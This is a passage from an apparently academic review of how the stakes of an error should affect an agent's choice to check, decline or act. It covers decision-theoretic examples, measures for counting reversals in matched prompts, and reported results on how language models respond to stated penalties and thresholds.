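Wang and colleagues ran one experiment that held the action and the evidence constant and changed only the total loss, with 500 cases at each of three levels. Their gate checked in 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. At the highest level, it let no harmful actions through, whereas a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through in 64.2% of cases. The gate computes the value of each check from the loss, so it was bound to check more as the loss rose, and the experiment measures how much that calculation matters.

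Multiplying every payoff by the same number is a different change, and should not affect the choice. With *p* = 0.05 and a 10-euro call, the agent should ship a 100-euro parcel unchecked, since the expected loss of 5 euros is less than the cost of the call. If the parcel is worth 100,000 euros and the call costs 10,000, the expected loss is 5,000 euros, and the agent should again ship unchecked. A model that does so in both cases has made no mistake, even though the second prompt looks far more serious.

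The result is different if the price of information stays fixed while everything else grows. Whitmeyer proves that multiplying an agent's payoffs by a factor *k* never lowers the value of any information exactly when *k* is at least 1. Repeating a decision has the same effect. A 10-euro call to check the address isn't worth making for one 50-euro parcel with an expected loss of 2.50 euros. If the same call settles the address for ten such parcels, the expected loss is 25 euros and the agent should phone.

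When declining scores 0, whether to answer depends only on the ratio of penalty to reward and the chance of being right. An experimenter who raises the penalty for a mistake can therefore accidentally make answering more attractive, if the reward rises by a larger factor. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, answering has an expected score of −0.5, so the model should decline. If a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, the expected score is +4, so it should answer. The penalty has more than doubled, but the reward has grown tenfold, so the confidence needed to answer has fallen from 80% to 50%.

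Scaling every payoff leaves choices unchanged only for agents that care solely about average outcomes. For a risk-averse agent with a constant Arrow–Pratt coefficient, multiplying all sums of money by ten has the same effect on its choices as making it ten times as risk-averse. This need not lead to more checking. Whitmeyer shows that, in typical decision problems with a finite number of options, greater risk aversion does not reliably make information more valuable.

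For such agents, how a researcher measures the value of information also matters. One measure is the increase in expected utility that the information brings. Another is its buying price, the most the agent should pay for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the utility measure to compare problems when the agent's attitude to risk is important.

### When checking or declining gets dearer

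A check takes time, and a delay may cost more when more is at stake. Suppose *p* is 0.05 for both parcels in this example. The first is a 100-euro parcel of books. A call costs 3 euros, which is less than the 5-euro expected loss from shipping unchecked, so the agent should phone. The second is a 1,000-euro parcel of medicine that has to stay cold, and some of it would spoil while the agent waited for the customer to ring back. Including the spoilage, the call costs 60 euros, which is more than the 50-euro expected loss from shipping unchecked, so the agent should ship without calling.

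The cost of error, *L*, has risen tenfold, but the cost of checking has risen twentyfold. Checking is worthwhile when its cost, as a share of *L*, is below the chance of error, *p*. Here *p* is 5% and the share has risen from 3% to 6%, so checking is no longer worthwhile.

A cost of delay that is merely proportional to *L* would not be enough to justify a reversal. If a check costs a fixed fee *f* plus a share *s* of the cost of error, its advantage over acting unchecked is

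$$pL - (f + sL) = (p-s)L - f .$$

If *s* is smaller than *p*, the advantage of checking rises with *L* and crosses zero once. If *s* is equal to or larger than *p*, checking is never worthwhile. In both cases, the agent should never check at a lower *L* but act without checking at a higher one. Such a reversal is justified only if the cost of checking grows faster than the stakes over some range, as it does between the books and the medicine.

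The loss from declining can also grow with the stakes. Suppose that *p* is 0.2 and no check is available. If a mistake causes a loss of 100 and declining causes a loss of 10, the agent should decline, because acting has an expected loss of 20. If those losses rise to 1,000 and 300, the agent should act, because acting has an expected loss of 200. Many real decisions have this structure. A surgeon who turns away a patient with a minor complaint does little harm, but turning away a patient with a ruptured appendix may be fatal. If a prompt describes a high-stakes emergency, a model that acts without checking may simply be responding to the emergency.

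### When the stakes are evidence

The size of a payment can be evidence of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose 2% of a firm's payment requests contain a wrong account number, the firm loses the whole amount if it pays one, and confirming a number costs 10 euros. Paying a 1,000-euro request without confirming the number then carries an expected loss of 20 euros, so the clerk handling it should confirm.

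The firm's finance department screens every request for 50,000 euros or more before it reaches the clerk. The screening stops 99.5% of the faulty requests and none of the good ones. Among the requests that get through, the probability of a wrong number is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.005}{0.02 \times 0.005 + 0.98} \approx 0.0001 .$$

The expected loss on a 50,000-euro payment is now about 5 euros, so the clerk should pay without confirming. If the screening stopped only 98% of faulty requests, the expected loss would be about 20 euros and the clerk should confirm the number. Because the stakes are fifty times higher, the probability of error has to fall by considerably more than a factor of fifty before the clerk can skip a check that was worth making at 1,000 euros.

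Huang's formula for the most that an agent should pay for a perfect check gives the same result. If the total loss from relying on a bad record is 1,000 and the free evidence has a strength of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent should pay at most 50. If the loss is 10,000 and the evidence has a strength of 0.995, the agent should pay at most 25. A check that costs 40 is therefore worth buying only at the lower stakes. The most the agent should pay falls to zero as the free evidence becomes decisive.

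The clerk may not even need to know about the screening. If large payments usually go through extra controls, the amount alone is a reason to lower *p*. The amount can also be a reason to raise *p*, because fraudsters prefer large payments. A clerk who thinks so will check more often as the amount rises, and an observer might wrongly attribute the whole increase to the higher cost of error.

Language models might draw similar inferences from a penalty in a prompt. A heavy penalty could suggest that the question is a trick, or that the examiner thinks it is easy enough to expect a certain answer. An experimenter can weaken these inferences by assigning the penalties at random and telling the model so.

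The agent's own earlier checks are also evidence. If it phones about a 100-euro parcel and the customer confirms the address, it can ship a 1,000-euro parcel to the same address an hour later without calling again. The agent knew more when it made the second choice, even though the two choices look like a reversal in the log. An experimenter can prevent earlier checks from affecting later choices by asking each version of a question in a fresh conversation.

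### When checking brings its own reward

People sometimes investigate because they hope to find something. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2026) models this with a sequence of people who each decide whether to act on a claim. Each person sees what earlier people did and receives a private hint. An information cascade begins when people ignore their own hints and follow the others. Before deciding, a person can pay for a public test. The test may prove a true claim but never a false one, and the first person to obtain a proof receives a reward, such as a prize or a reputation.

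The test can therefore benefit the person in two ways. It may improve their own decision, which matters most when they are evenly torn. It may also bring the reward, which is more likely the more plausible the claim is. In one of the paper's examples, a right decision is worth 1, the test costs 0.70, the reward is 2, and the test proves a true claim half the time. The gains for four levels of belief are as follows.

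| Belief that the claim is true | Gain from a better decision | Expected reward | Total gain | Worth 0.70? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | no |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | yes |
| 65% | 0.025 | 0.65 | 0.675 | no |
| 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | yes |

The test is worth running if the person thinks the claim is between about 47% and 60% likely, or more than 70% likely, but not if they think it is between 60% and 70% likely. At 80%, the test can't change the person's decision, because the claim would still be two-thirds likely after a failed test. The person would run it only for the chance of the reward.

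Monotonicity fails here in belief, but not in the stakes. Suppose a right decision is worth *L* instead of 1, while the cost of the test and the reward stay the same. The gain from a better decision is then multiplied by *L*, so the total gain cannot fall as *L* rises. At a belief of 65%, for example, the test becomes worthwhile once *L* is above 2.

A reward for checking can justify a reversal only if it shrinks as the stakes rise. Suppose *p* is 0.05, a call costs 10 euros, and calls to private customers lead to extra sales worth 8 euros on average, while calls to businesses lead to none. The agent should phone a private customer about a 100-euro parcel, because the call is worth 5 + 8 = 13 euros on average. It should not phone a business about a 150-euro parcel, because that call is worth only 7.50 euros on average.

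Cheredina and Lukyanov also show that one agent's check can change another's beliefs, even when it finds nothing. Suppose that, in the same example, people start out thinking the claim is 50% likely and have private hints that are right 80% of the time. Only someone with a favourable hint finds the test worth running, so onlookers can infer that the hint was favourable, which multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 4. The failed test then halves those odds, so onlookers end up thinking the claim is two-thirds likely, more than they believed before the test. Agents that can see each other's checks therefore don't keep a fixed probability of error.

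### The bank cases

Philosophers have debated whether higher stakes can take away a person's knowledge. In an example by Keith DeRose (1992), a man plans to deposit a cheque on a Friday afternoon, finds long queues at the bank and considers coming back on Saturday. The bank was open when he went there on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If nothing urgent depends on the deposit, he says that he knows the bank will be open and goes home. If an important payment will fail unless the money arrives in time, he says that he doesn't know, and goes in to make sure.

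DeRose used the example to argue that the standard for applying the word "know" varies with the speaker's situation. Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), used similar cases to argue for the stronger claim that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for that person. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a related view, based on a link between knowledge and action. Roughly, if you know that the bank will be open on Saturday, you are entitled to act on it, so if the stakes are too high for you to be entitled to act on it, you don't know it.

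These views do not require any change in *p*. DeRose specifies that the man is just as confident in the urgent case as in the other. The stakes change whether he may treat the matter as settled. Suppose he gives a 2% chance to the bank being closed on Saturday, and going in now would take time he values at 10 euros. If missing the deposit would cost 50 euros, the expected loss from going home is 1 euro, so he should go home. If it would cost 5,000 euros, the expected loss is 100 euros, so he should go in. The break-even rule leads to the same choices as Stanley's view without using the concept of knowledge.

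Some people might instead become less sure as the stakes rise. Then *p* rises with *L*, which further strengthens the case for checking. Neither account gives the man a reason to check when little depends on the deposit but go home when a lot does. That would require him to become more confident because the stakes were higher, and the example contains no evidence to justify that.

### What an experimenter must hold constant

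A pair of choices counts as evidence of inconsistency only if the higher-stakes version differs from the lower-stakes one in *L* alone. The following must stay the same:

- the probability of error, including any hints about it in the prompt
- what the agent has learned from earlier questions, earlier checks or other agents
- the cost of a check, including the cost of delay
- the number and reliability of the checks on offer
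- whether the agent can decline, and what declining costs
- the reward for a correct answer, where the alternative to answering is to decline
- any benefit from checking apart from avoiding the mistake

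## How reversals are counted in sets of matched questions

If an experiment varies only the stakes, a reversal is evidence of inconsistency. The strength of that evidence depends on how many reversals the model would produce by chance, which depends on how the experimenter counts them.

### Building a matched set

The experimenter writes one prompt with a blank for the cost of error. In the shipping example, the prompt might give the age of the address, the 10-euro price of a phone call, and a blank for the loss if the parcel goes to the wrong place. The experimenter then fills the blank with 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 euros to make a matched set of five prompts. The model gets each one in a fresh conversation.

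The five costs of an error should lie on both sides of the break-even point. With a 10-euro call, they do so for any model that estimates the probability of error at between 1% and 20%. A model that estimates it at 0.5% should ship all five parcels unchecked, and its answers would look the same as those of a model that ignored the cost of an error.

Changing only one thing is harder when the prompt describes it in words. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, asked models to choose between two outcomes, with no option to check or decline. They rewrote one of the outcomes in seven grades, for example from ten minutes of faint contentment to ten minutes of the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. A reversal might then mean only that the grades were badly written, so the researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, compare and rank them, and kept the 100 sets of grades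 out of 146 that passed all their tests. A penalty stated as an amount doesn't need this check, because losing 400 euros is clearly worse than losing 200.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested models on three dilemmas in which a software agent could act or hold back. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak and can intervene without approval or wait for a human. Each dilemma had five levels of severity and five wordings, and the researchers ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. Using every wording at every level is a useful control, because if each level had its own wording, an effect of the wording could be mistaken for an effect of the stakes.

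The paraphrases also show how much a model's behaviour changes when only the wording does. In this experiment, the rate of acting differed by as much as 99 percentage points between wordings of the same level. For a model that varies this much, a 10-point fall in checking from one cost of error to the next is weak evidence of a reversal.

The count of out-of-order decisions also depends on how each reply is classified. In Moon's experiment, models could answer or decline, and a grader model classified every reply. Moon also tried a simpler rule that counted a reply as declining if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "not sure". For three versions of the model OLMo 3, the grader found out-of-order decisions on 30% to 40% of questions and the simpler rule on 32% to 54%. The other nine model versions rarely declined in their first sentence, so the rule found them on at most 2.3% of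 questions, compared with up to 8.6% for the grader.

If the model can also decline, declining should count the same as checking, so that only a switch from checking or declining to acting without checking is a reversal.

### Five counts for one pattern

Suppose a model acts at 50 euros, checks at 100, acts at 200, and checks at 400 and 1,000. The only reversal is between 100 and 200, but there are several ways to report it.

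- **Adjacent pairs.** Five costs make four neighbouring pairs, of which 1 is reversed.
- **All pairs.** Five costs make ten pairs, of which 1 is reversed.
- **Pairs whose choices differ.** The model acted twice and checked three times, which makes six pairs with one of each. Of these, 1 is reversed.
- **Sets.** The set contains a reversal, so 1 set of 1 is out of order.
- **Changes needed.** Changing 1 choice of the five, at either 100 or 200 euros, would put the set in order.

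The same answers therefore give a violation rate of 10%, 17%, 20%, 25% or 100%. To interpret any of these rates, we need to know the rate for a model whose answers don't depend on the stakes.

A pattern is in order if the model acts up to some cost and checks from there on. With *k* costs there are *k* + 1 such patterns, because the switch can come before the first cost, after the last, or in any gap between them. A model that flipped a coin each time would produce all 2<sup>*k*</sup> patterns equally often, so the share of its sets out of order would be

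$$1 - \frac{k+1}{2^k}.$$

If each decision to check were a coin flip, the chance of at least one reversal in a set would be 50% with three costs, 81% with five and 94% with seven. The share of sets with a reversal therefore can't be compared between experiments with different numbers of costs. The other ways of counting reversals have their own baselines.

| Count | This pattern | Average for coin-flipping |
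|---|---:|---:|
| Adjacent pairs reversed | 25% | 25% |
| All pairs reversed | 10% | 25% |
| Reversed among pairs whose choices differ | 17% | 50% |
| Sets out of order | 100% | 81% |
| Choices to change | 20% | 22.5% |

Judged by adjacent pairs, the model does no better than a coin. Judged by the pairs whose choices differ, it does three times better.

Counting adjacent pairs also gives little weight to a long reversal. If the model acts at 50 euros, checks at 100 and 200, and acts at 400 and 1,000, only one adjacent pair is still reversed. But four of the ten possible pairs are now reversed, and two choices would have to change to remove the reversals.

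The denominator can change which of two models looks better. Suppose each model answers 100 sets of five questions. Model A acts without checking at every cost in 90 sets and checks only at the lowest cost in the other 10. Model B acts without checking at the three lower costs and checks at the two higher ones in 80 sets, and gives the pattern above in the other 20.

| Count | Model A | Model B |
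|---|---:|---:|
| Sets out of order | 10% | 20% |
| Adjacent pairs reversed | 2.5% | 5% |
| Choices to change | 2% | 4% |
| All pairs reversed | 4% | 2% |
| Reversed among pairs whose choices differ | 100% | 3.3% |

Model A looks twice as good on the first three counts and worse on the last two. It almost never checks, and when it does, it checks the cheapest parcel.

None of these counts reflects how much money a reversal wastes. The swap argument shows that a reversal between *L*₁ and *L*₂ wastes at least *p*(*L*₂ − *L*₁), so this amount could serve as a weight. If *p* is 0.05, checking at 100 euros and acting at 200 wastes at least 5 euros, while checking at 50 and acting at 1,000 wastes at least 47.50.

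### Flat policies score zero

A flat policy has no reversals, so it scores zero on every count except the one based on pairs whose choices differ, which is undefined because there are no such pairs. A nearly flat policy also scores well. A model that ignores the stakes and checks at random 90% of the time has reversals in 34% of five-cost sets, far fewer than if it checked half the time. If it checks 99% of the time, it has reversals in 4% of sets.

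A violation rate should therefore be reported with a measure of responsiveness, such as the checking rate at the highest stakes minus the rate at the lowest. This difference is −10 percentage points for Model A and +100 for Model B.

Ajayi and colleagues compared every grade on each ladder with 30 fixed alternatives, which gave 3,000 seven-point curves per model. A curve passed their main test if the model never chose a higher grade less often than a lower one. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the lowest share of curves with a statistically significant trend, 58.0%, and its average curve was nearly flat. The base version of GLM-4.5, which had only been pre-trained, passed on 10.1% of its curves, but 87.4% of all its curves had a significant trend. The pass rate alone therefore doesn't show how often a model's choices follow a detectable trend.

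Opus 4.6 could reasonably prefer saving a life to every grade of a ten-minute pleasure, so its flat responses were not necessarily wrong. A low responsiveness score shows only that the model had few opportunities to fail.

### Single runs and rates

Because a language model's choices vary between runs, its reversals can appear in single runs, in rates of checking, or in both. Suppose that a model checks 40% of the time at 100 euros and 60% of the time at 1,000. Its rates are in order. If the experimenter runs each version once, the chance of seeing a check at 100 and no check at 1,000 is

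$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.16 .$$

So 16% of such tests show a reversal. If the rates were swapped, with 60% at 100 euros and 40% at 1,000, a single run of each would show the reversal only 36% of the time.

The problem grows with the number of costs. If a model's checking rate rises evenly from 10% to 90% over five costs, 41% of its sets will still be out of order when each question is run once.

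Real models can be this inconsistent. Moon asked four of them the same 100 questions five times each, with the threshold fixed at 0.75 and random sampling on. OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions, compared with 67% for SmolLM3, 79% for Tulu 3 and 82% for OLMo 2.

Switching sampling off, as Moon did in the main experiment, does not remove the problem. The prompt still differs slightly at each threshold, and if a model is close to the boundary between answering and declining, a small change in wording may change its decision in either direction.

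Repeated runs replace each single choice with a rate, which can measure noise only if the model's answers can vary between identical trials. Ajayi and colleagues gave each comparison 20 trials, ten with the two outcomes in each order, but they set the model to choose its most likely reply every time. Ten trials in the same order are then close to ten copies of one trial, and a model that always picked whichever outcome came first would score 50% without any randomness. Such trials are a good control for the order of the options but provide little information about noise.

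### Testing whether a reversal is real

When an experiment has many questions but only one run of each version, a paired test can show whether the model checks more often when the stakes are higher. McNemar's test ignores questions where the model made the same choice in both versions. If the stakes have no effect, the remaining questions should split about evenly between those where the model checks only in the high-stakes version and those where it checks only in the low-stakes version.

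*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) uses this test to compare answer formats. Claude Opus 5 received 20 flawed engineering problems about beams in each format and could decline to give the quantities asked for. It rejected 12 problems only when it could decline each answer separately, and one problem only when it had to give a single verdict on the whole. If the format made no difference, a 12-to-1 split or a more uneven one would occur with probability

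$$2 \times \frac{1 + 13}{2^{13}} \approx 0.0034 .$$

In a test of stakes, the same split would be good evidence that checking increases with the stakes, but it would not show whether the one question that went the other way was a real reversal or noise. To find out, the experimenter has to repeat that question many times at each level of stakes. If the model then checked on 16 of 20 runs at the lower stakes and 6 of 20 at the higher, noise would be an unlikely explanation, because a fall that large would occur in only about one in a thousand experiments if the underlying rate of checking were the same at both levels.

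A set of five costs contains ten pairs, and testing each pair separately would produce false alarms. Tests that use the whole order avoid this. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which Ajayi and colleagues applied to their curves, compares every trial at a lower level with every trial at a higher one to determine whether values tend to rise with the level. A significant result means that there is a trend, but the trend can still have dips, so GLM-4.5's base version could have a significant trend in most of its curves and fail the strict test on most of them.

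To test for dips, an experimenter can assume that the true checking rates never fall as the cost of error rises, then see whether the data contradict this. Isotonic regression finds the rates closest to the observed ones that satisfy this assumption. Suppose the checking rates at five increasing costs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The regression averages the two that are out of order, which gives 0.1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.6 and 0.9. The experimenter can then simulate many experiments from these fitted rates and see how often noise alone produces a departure from the assumed order as large as the observed one.

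How easily chance could produce a dip from 0.3 to 0.2 depends heavily on the number of runs. With 20 runs at each cost, the dip is a difference of two runs. If the true rate were 0.25 at both costs, a fall of at least 0.1 would occur in about 29% of experiments with 20 runs at each cost, and in fewer than one in a thousand with 500.

The regression also measures how serious a departure is. In this example, the fitted curve explains 99% of the variation in the observed rates but fails the strict test. Ajayi and colleagues found an average of 93% across their models, though only 59.5% of curves passed the strict test. A slide in *Incoherent Values?*, a presentation from MINT, the laboratory where two of the paper's authors work, shows a curve that failed. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between saving one alligator from death and different levels of human happiness, and its preference for happiness fell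 at two of the six increases in level.

### Net movement over total movement

Libert and colleagues summarise a model's rates in a single number, *M*. Write *a*<sub>*j*</sub> for the rate of acting at level *j*, averaged over the paraphrases, with *J* levels in all. The total movement *T* and the net movement *N* are

$$T = \sum_{j=1}^{J-1} |a_{j+1} - a_j| , \qquad N = |a_J - a_1| ,$$

and *M*, before any correction for noise, is *N*/*T*. If the rate only rises or only falls, the two are equal and *M* is 1. If it ends where it started after moving about, *M* is 0.

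Suppose the rates of acting are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The total movement is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0 and the net movement is 0.8, so *M* is 0.8. The total movement exceeds the net movement by 0.2, twice the size of the one rise, because the rate goes up by 0.1 and then has to come down by the same amount.

Noise adds to *T* even when the true rate never changes, so Libert and colleagues estimate how much excess movement it would produce on average:

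$$E = \sqrt{2/\pi}\,\big( s_{1,2} + s_{2,3} + \dots + s_{J-1,J} - s_{1,J} \big), \qquad s_{i,j} = \sqrt{\frac{a_i(1-a_i) + a_j(1-a_j)}{n}} .$$

Here *n* is the number of runs per level, 500 in their experiment, and *s*<sub>*i,j*</sub> is the standard error of the difference between the rates at levels *i* and *j*. The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute difference. The corrected measure is

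$$M = \frac{N}{T - E}$$

if *T* − *N* is larger than both *E* and (*J* − 1)/*n*, and 1 otherwise. The second limit prevents a few stray runs from counting as a reversal when the rates are close to 0 or 1.

In the example, *E* is 0.069, so the corrected *M* is 0.8/0.931, or 0.86. With 20 runs per level instead of 500, *E* would be 0.35, which is more than the observed excess of 0.2, so the same five rates would receive a perfect score.

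Even with this correction, a model with no real reversal can have an *M* well below 1. *E* is the average excess under pure noise, and a model with a constant true rate near one half will exceed that average in about half of all experiments. A significance test would set a higher threshold than *E*.

The correction also covers only variation between runs. A rise in the average from 0.7 to 0.8 could come from a single paraphrase whose rate jumps from 0.3 to 0.8 while the other four stay at 0.8. With 100 runs of each wording, that jump is not sampling noise, but it may be due more to one sentence in the prompt than to the stakes.

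A perfectly flat policy also scores 1, so *M* needs a measure of responsiveness beside it as much as the other counts do.

*M* allows movement in either direction. Libert and colleagues wanted this because their dilemmas have no agreed right answer, and a higher level can favour different choices in different dilemmas. In the chemical leak, for example, waiting does more harm at higher levels, so a model may have good reason to act more often. But direction matters in a test of checking, where a model that checked 90% of the time at the lowest cost and 10% at the highest, falling steadily in between, would get a perfect *M* even though every step was in the wrong direction.

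A signed version solves this. If *r*<sub>*j*</sub> is the rate of checking at cost *j*, one can use

$$\frac{r_J - r_1}{\sum_{j=1}^{J-1} |r_{j+1} - r_j|} ,$$

which runs from −1 for a steady fall to +1 for a steady rise. If a model acts whenever it does not check, the example above has checking rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and a score of +0.8. The same rates in reverse order would score −0.8. A flat policy has no movement to divide by, so it gets no score at all, which is better than getting a perfect one.

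### The share of questions out of order

Moon counts questions instead of averaging over them. Let *d*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) be 1 if the model declines question *i* at the stated threshold *t*, and 0 if it answers. With thresholds *t*₁ to *t*<sub>*k*</sub> in rising order and *n* questions, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{n} \, \#\{\, i : d_i(t_j) > d_i(t_{j+1}) \text{ for some } j \,\} .$$

The reversal rate is the share of questions that the model declines at one threshold and answers at the next. Checking adjacent thresholds is enough, because any out-of-order pattern contains at least one adjacent reversal.

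An average can hide all such reversals. Suppose that a model declines half of the questions only at the lower threshold and the other half only at the higher one. It declines 50% of the time at both thresholds, so *M* would be 1, yet half of the questions are out of order. But if each question is run once per threshold and the rate of declining falls by 10 points from one threshold to the next, at least 10% of the questions must be out of order.

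The share of questions with at least one reversal that would be expected by chance depends on the number of thresholds and how often the model declines. Moon used five thresholds with one prompt format and three with another. A model that decided whether to answer by flipping a coin would have reversals on 81% of questions with five thresholds and 50% with three. The highest share in the experiment, 40% with five thresholds, came from a version of OLMo 3 that declined about 70% of the time. A model that declined at random at that rate would have reversals on 71% of questions. Moon does not treat the share as a failure rate, because noise could add reversals and stating a threshold could itself change how confident a model is.

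### Reversals in stated probabilities

Reversals can also be counted in numerical estimates. In one *OptimismBench* test (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), models estimated the chance of an outcome, from 0 to 100, as evidence for or against it grew stronger in four steps. The models had no decision to make, and nothing was at stake. The estimates should move steadily in one direction, and Cho and Koshiyama report how often they did not.

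In English, Cho and Koshiyama found a reversal rate between 28% and 33% for all five models they tested this way. The same models rated two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone only 0% to 10% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that training after the initial phase corrects single-step errors more easily than errors over a sequence of evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks because neighbouring steps of evidence may differ by only a few points, so a little noise can reverse their order. The reversal rate also gives a one-point fall the same weight as a forty-point fall.

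Random estimates would put half of all neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, whereas deciding whether to check by coin flip would reverse only a quarter. The rate of reversed pairs also can't be compared with Moon's share of questions, because the same number of reversals can be spread over few or many ladders. The test has 96 items, enough for 24 ladders of four steps, with 72 neighbouring pairs. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 29.2% corresponds to 21 reversed pairs, which could lie in anywhere from 7 to 21 ladders, or 29% to 88% of the total.

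## What language models do when the stated cost of error rises

The cleanest test of the principle would let a model buy a check at a fixed price, raise only the cost of error from one prompt to the next, and count how often the model checks less as that cost rises. None of the studies in this section does all of this. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) lets models buy checks but does not vary the cost of error on its own. Most of the other studies vary a stated penalty or threshold, but the model can only answer or decline. In these tests, some models hardly ever decline, whatever the penalty, and others decline less often as the threshold rises.

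### Penalties that change almost nothing

Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical licensing exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer, allowed the model to decline, and told it to maximise its expected score. A control version stated no penalty. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose from 1 to 100.

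A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong scores an average of 0.9 − 0.1λ per question, where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Its average is 0.8 at a penalty of 1, 0.4 at 5, −1.6 at 25 and −9.1 at 100, while declining every question would score 0. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner were among the least responsive to the penalty, and accuracy sometimes fell as it rose.

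The RiskEval test by Wang and colleagues (not the shipping-address paper) also let models decline to answer, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and asked how confident they were. As the penalty rose, the ten models in its main results, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, barely changed how often they declined or how confident they said they were. If their confidence had risen with the penalty, they would have had a reason to keep answering.

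The gap between confidence and decision is clearest in GPT-5-nano. At penalties of 10 and above, answering is the better choice only if the model is at least 91% confident. On HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions), GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51% at those penalties. Its decisions matched the best choice, given its own confidence, on only 19% of questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

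Wang and colleagues then discarded the models' decisions and applied the rule themselves, keeping an answer only when the stated confidence was above λ/(1 + λ). This improved all ten models' scores on HLE at high penalties, but every score was still below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question, because the models' stated confidence was too high. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence averaged 91% and differed from its actual accuracy by about 84 percentage points.

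Both studies report only average rates, but a model that almost never declines can have reversals on only a few questions. If a model declines 1% of questions at each of four penalties, at most 3% of questions can contain a reversal, because a reversal requires the model to decline at one of the three lower penalties and answer at a higher one.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so declining was always best. The stated scoring gave 4 points for a correct choice and deducted 0.5, 1 or 2 points for a wrong one. The analysis covered questions that a model had answered correctly every time when the right option was present. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of these questions at the three penalties, and the rates for the other five models were almost as steady. Changing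 the instructions had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash picked a wrong option 31% of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring, and 9% of the time when the prompt also included an instruction to decline if no option was valid.

These penalties were small relative to the reward. Even at the highest penalty, answering was the better choice for a model that thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. A model should have declined at all three penalties if it noticed that no option was valid, and answered at all three if it was convinced of its choice. Flat rates in this experiment are therefore weaker evidence that models ignore the stakes than flat rates up to a penalty of 100.

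### Partial responses

Wu and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on multiple-choice questions that they could decline to answer. Moon, reviewing this work, notes that the models declined more as the penalty grew, but less than the scoring required. On GPQA, where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, the six models averaged −3.66 points per question when the prompt mentioned neither the scoring nor declining, and −3.47 when it mentioned both.

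Under one scoring rule, a right answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point. Answering can never score better than declining, so the models don't need to estimate their confidence. Yet they declined only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions under this rule. When Wu and colleagues offered the same payoffs as a pure gamble with four options and no question, in 100 different wordings, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could work out which choice was better, but often did not when they also had a science question to answer.

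Splitting the task into three prompts, one to answer, one to estimate confidence and one to decide, raised the six-model average from −3.47 to −1.31. Two reasoning models showed a similar pattern. With a penalty of 8, telling the models the scoring rule changed o3-mini's score from −1.69 to −1.74 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.68 to −1.41. With three separate prompts, o3-mini scored −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 scored −0.23, which is still worse than if they had declined every question.

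Kalai and colleagues followed up their proposal to state the threshold with a case study in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Moon reports that they gave four frontier models 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, which the models could answer or decline. All four declined more as the threshold *t* rose. Their average scores per question, where declining everything scores 0, were as follows.

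| Model | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

On this scale, a wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. A negative score means the answers a model chose to give were right less often than the threshold required. The models became more selective about answering as the penalty rose, but not enough to offset it.

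A model can also respond in the right direction while declining too often. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that large models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. They also found that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%, where it should have answered any question it had more than a 10% chance of getting right.

### Rates that fall as the threshold rises

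Moon tested much smaller models, whose developers have released checkpoints (saved versions) from every stage of training after the initial one. The main set is four families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon used three checkpoints from each family: one saved after training on example replies, one saved after training on preferences between replies, and the final release.

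The 12 checkpoints answered 1,000 short factual questions. The prompt told the model to decline if its probability of being correct was below *t*, and said that declining would earn *t*. For 500 of the questions, Moon also tried a version with an added line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The models declined the following percentages of questions.

| | Rule alone, *t* = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With reply line, *t* = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
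|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 3, released | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3, released | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
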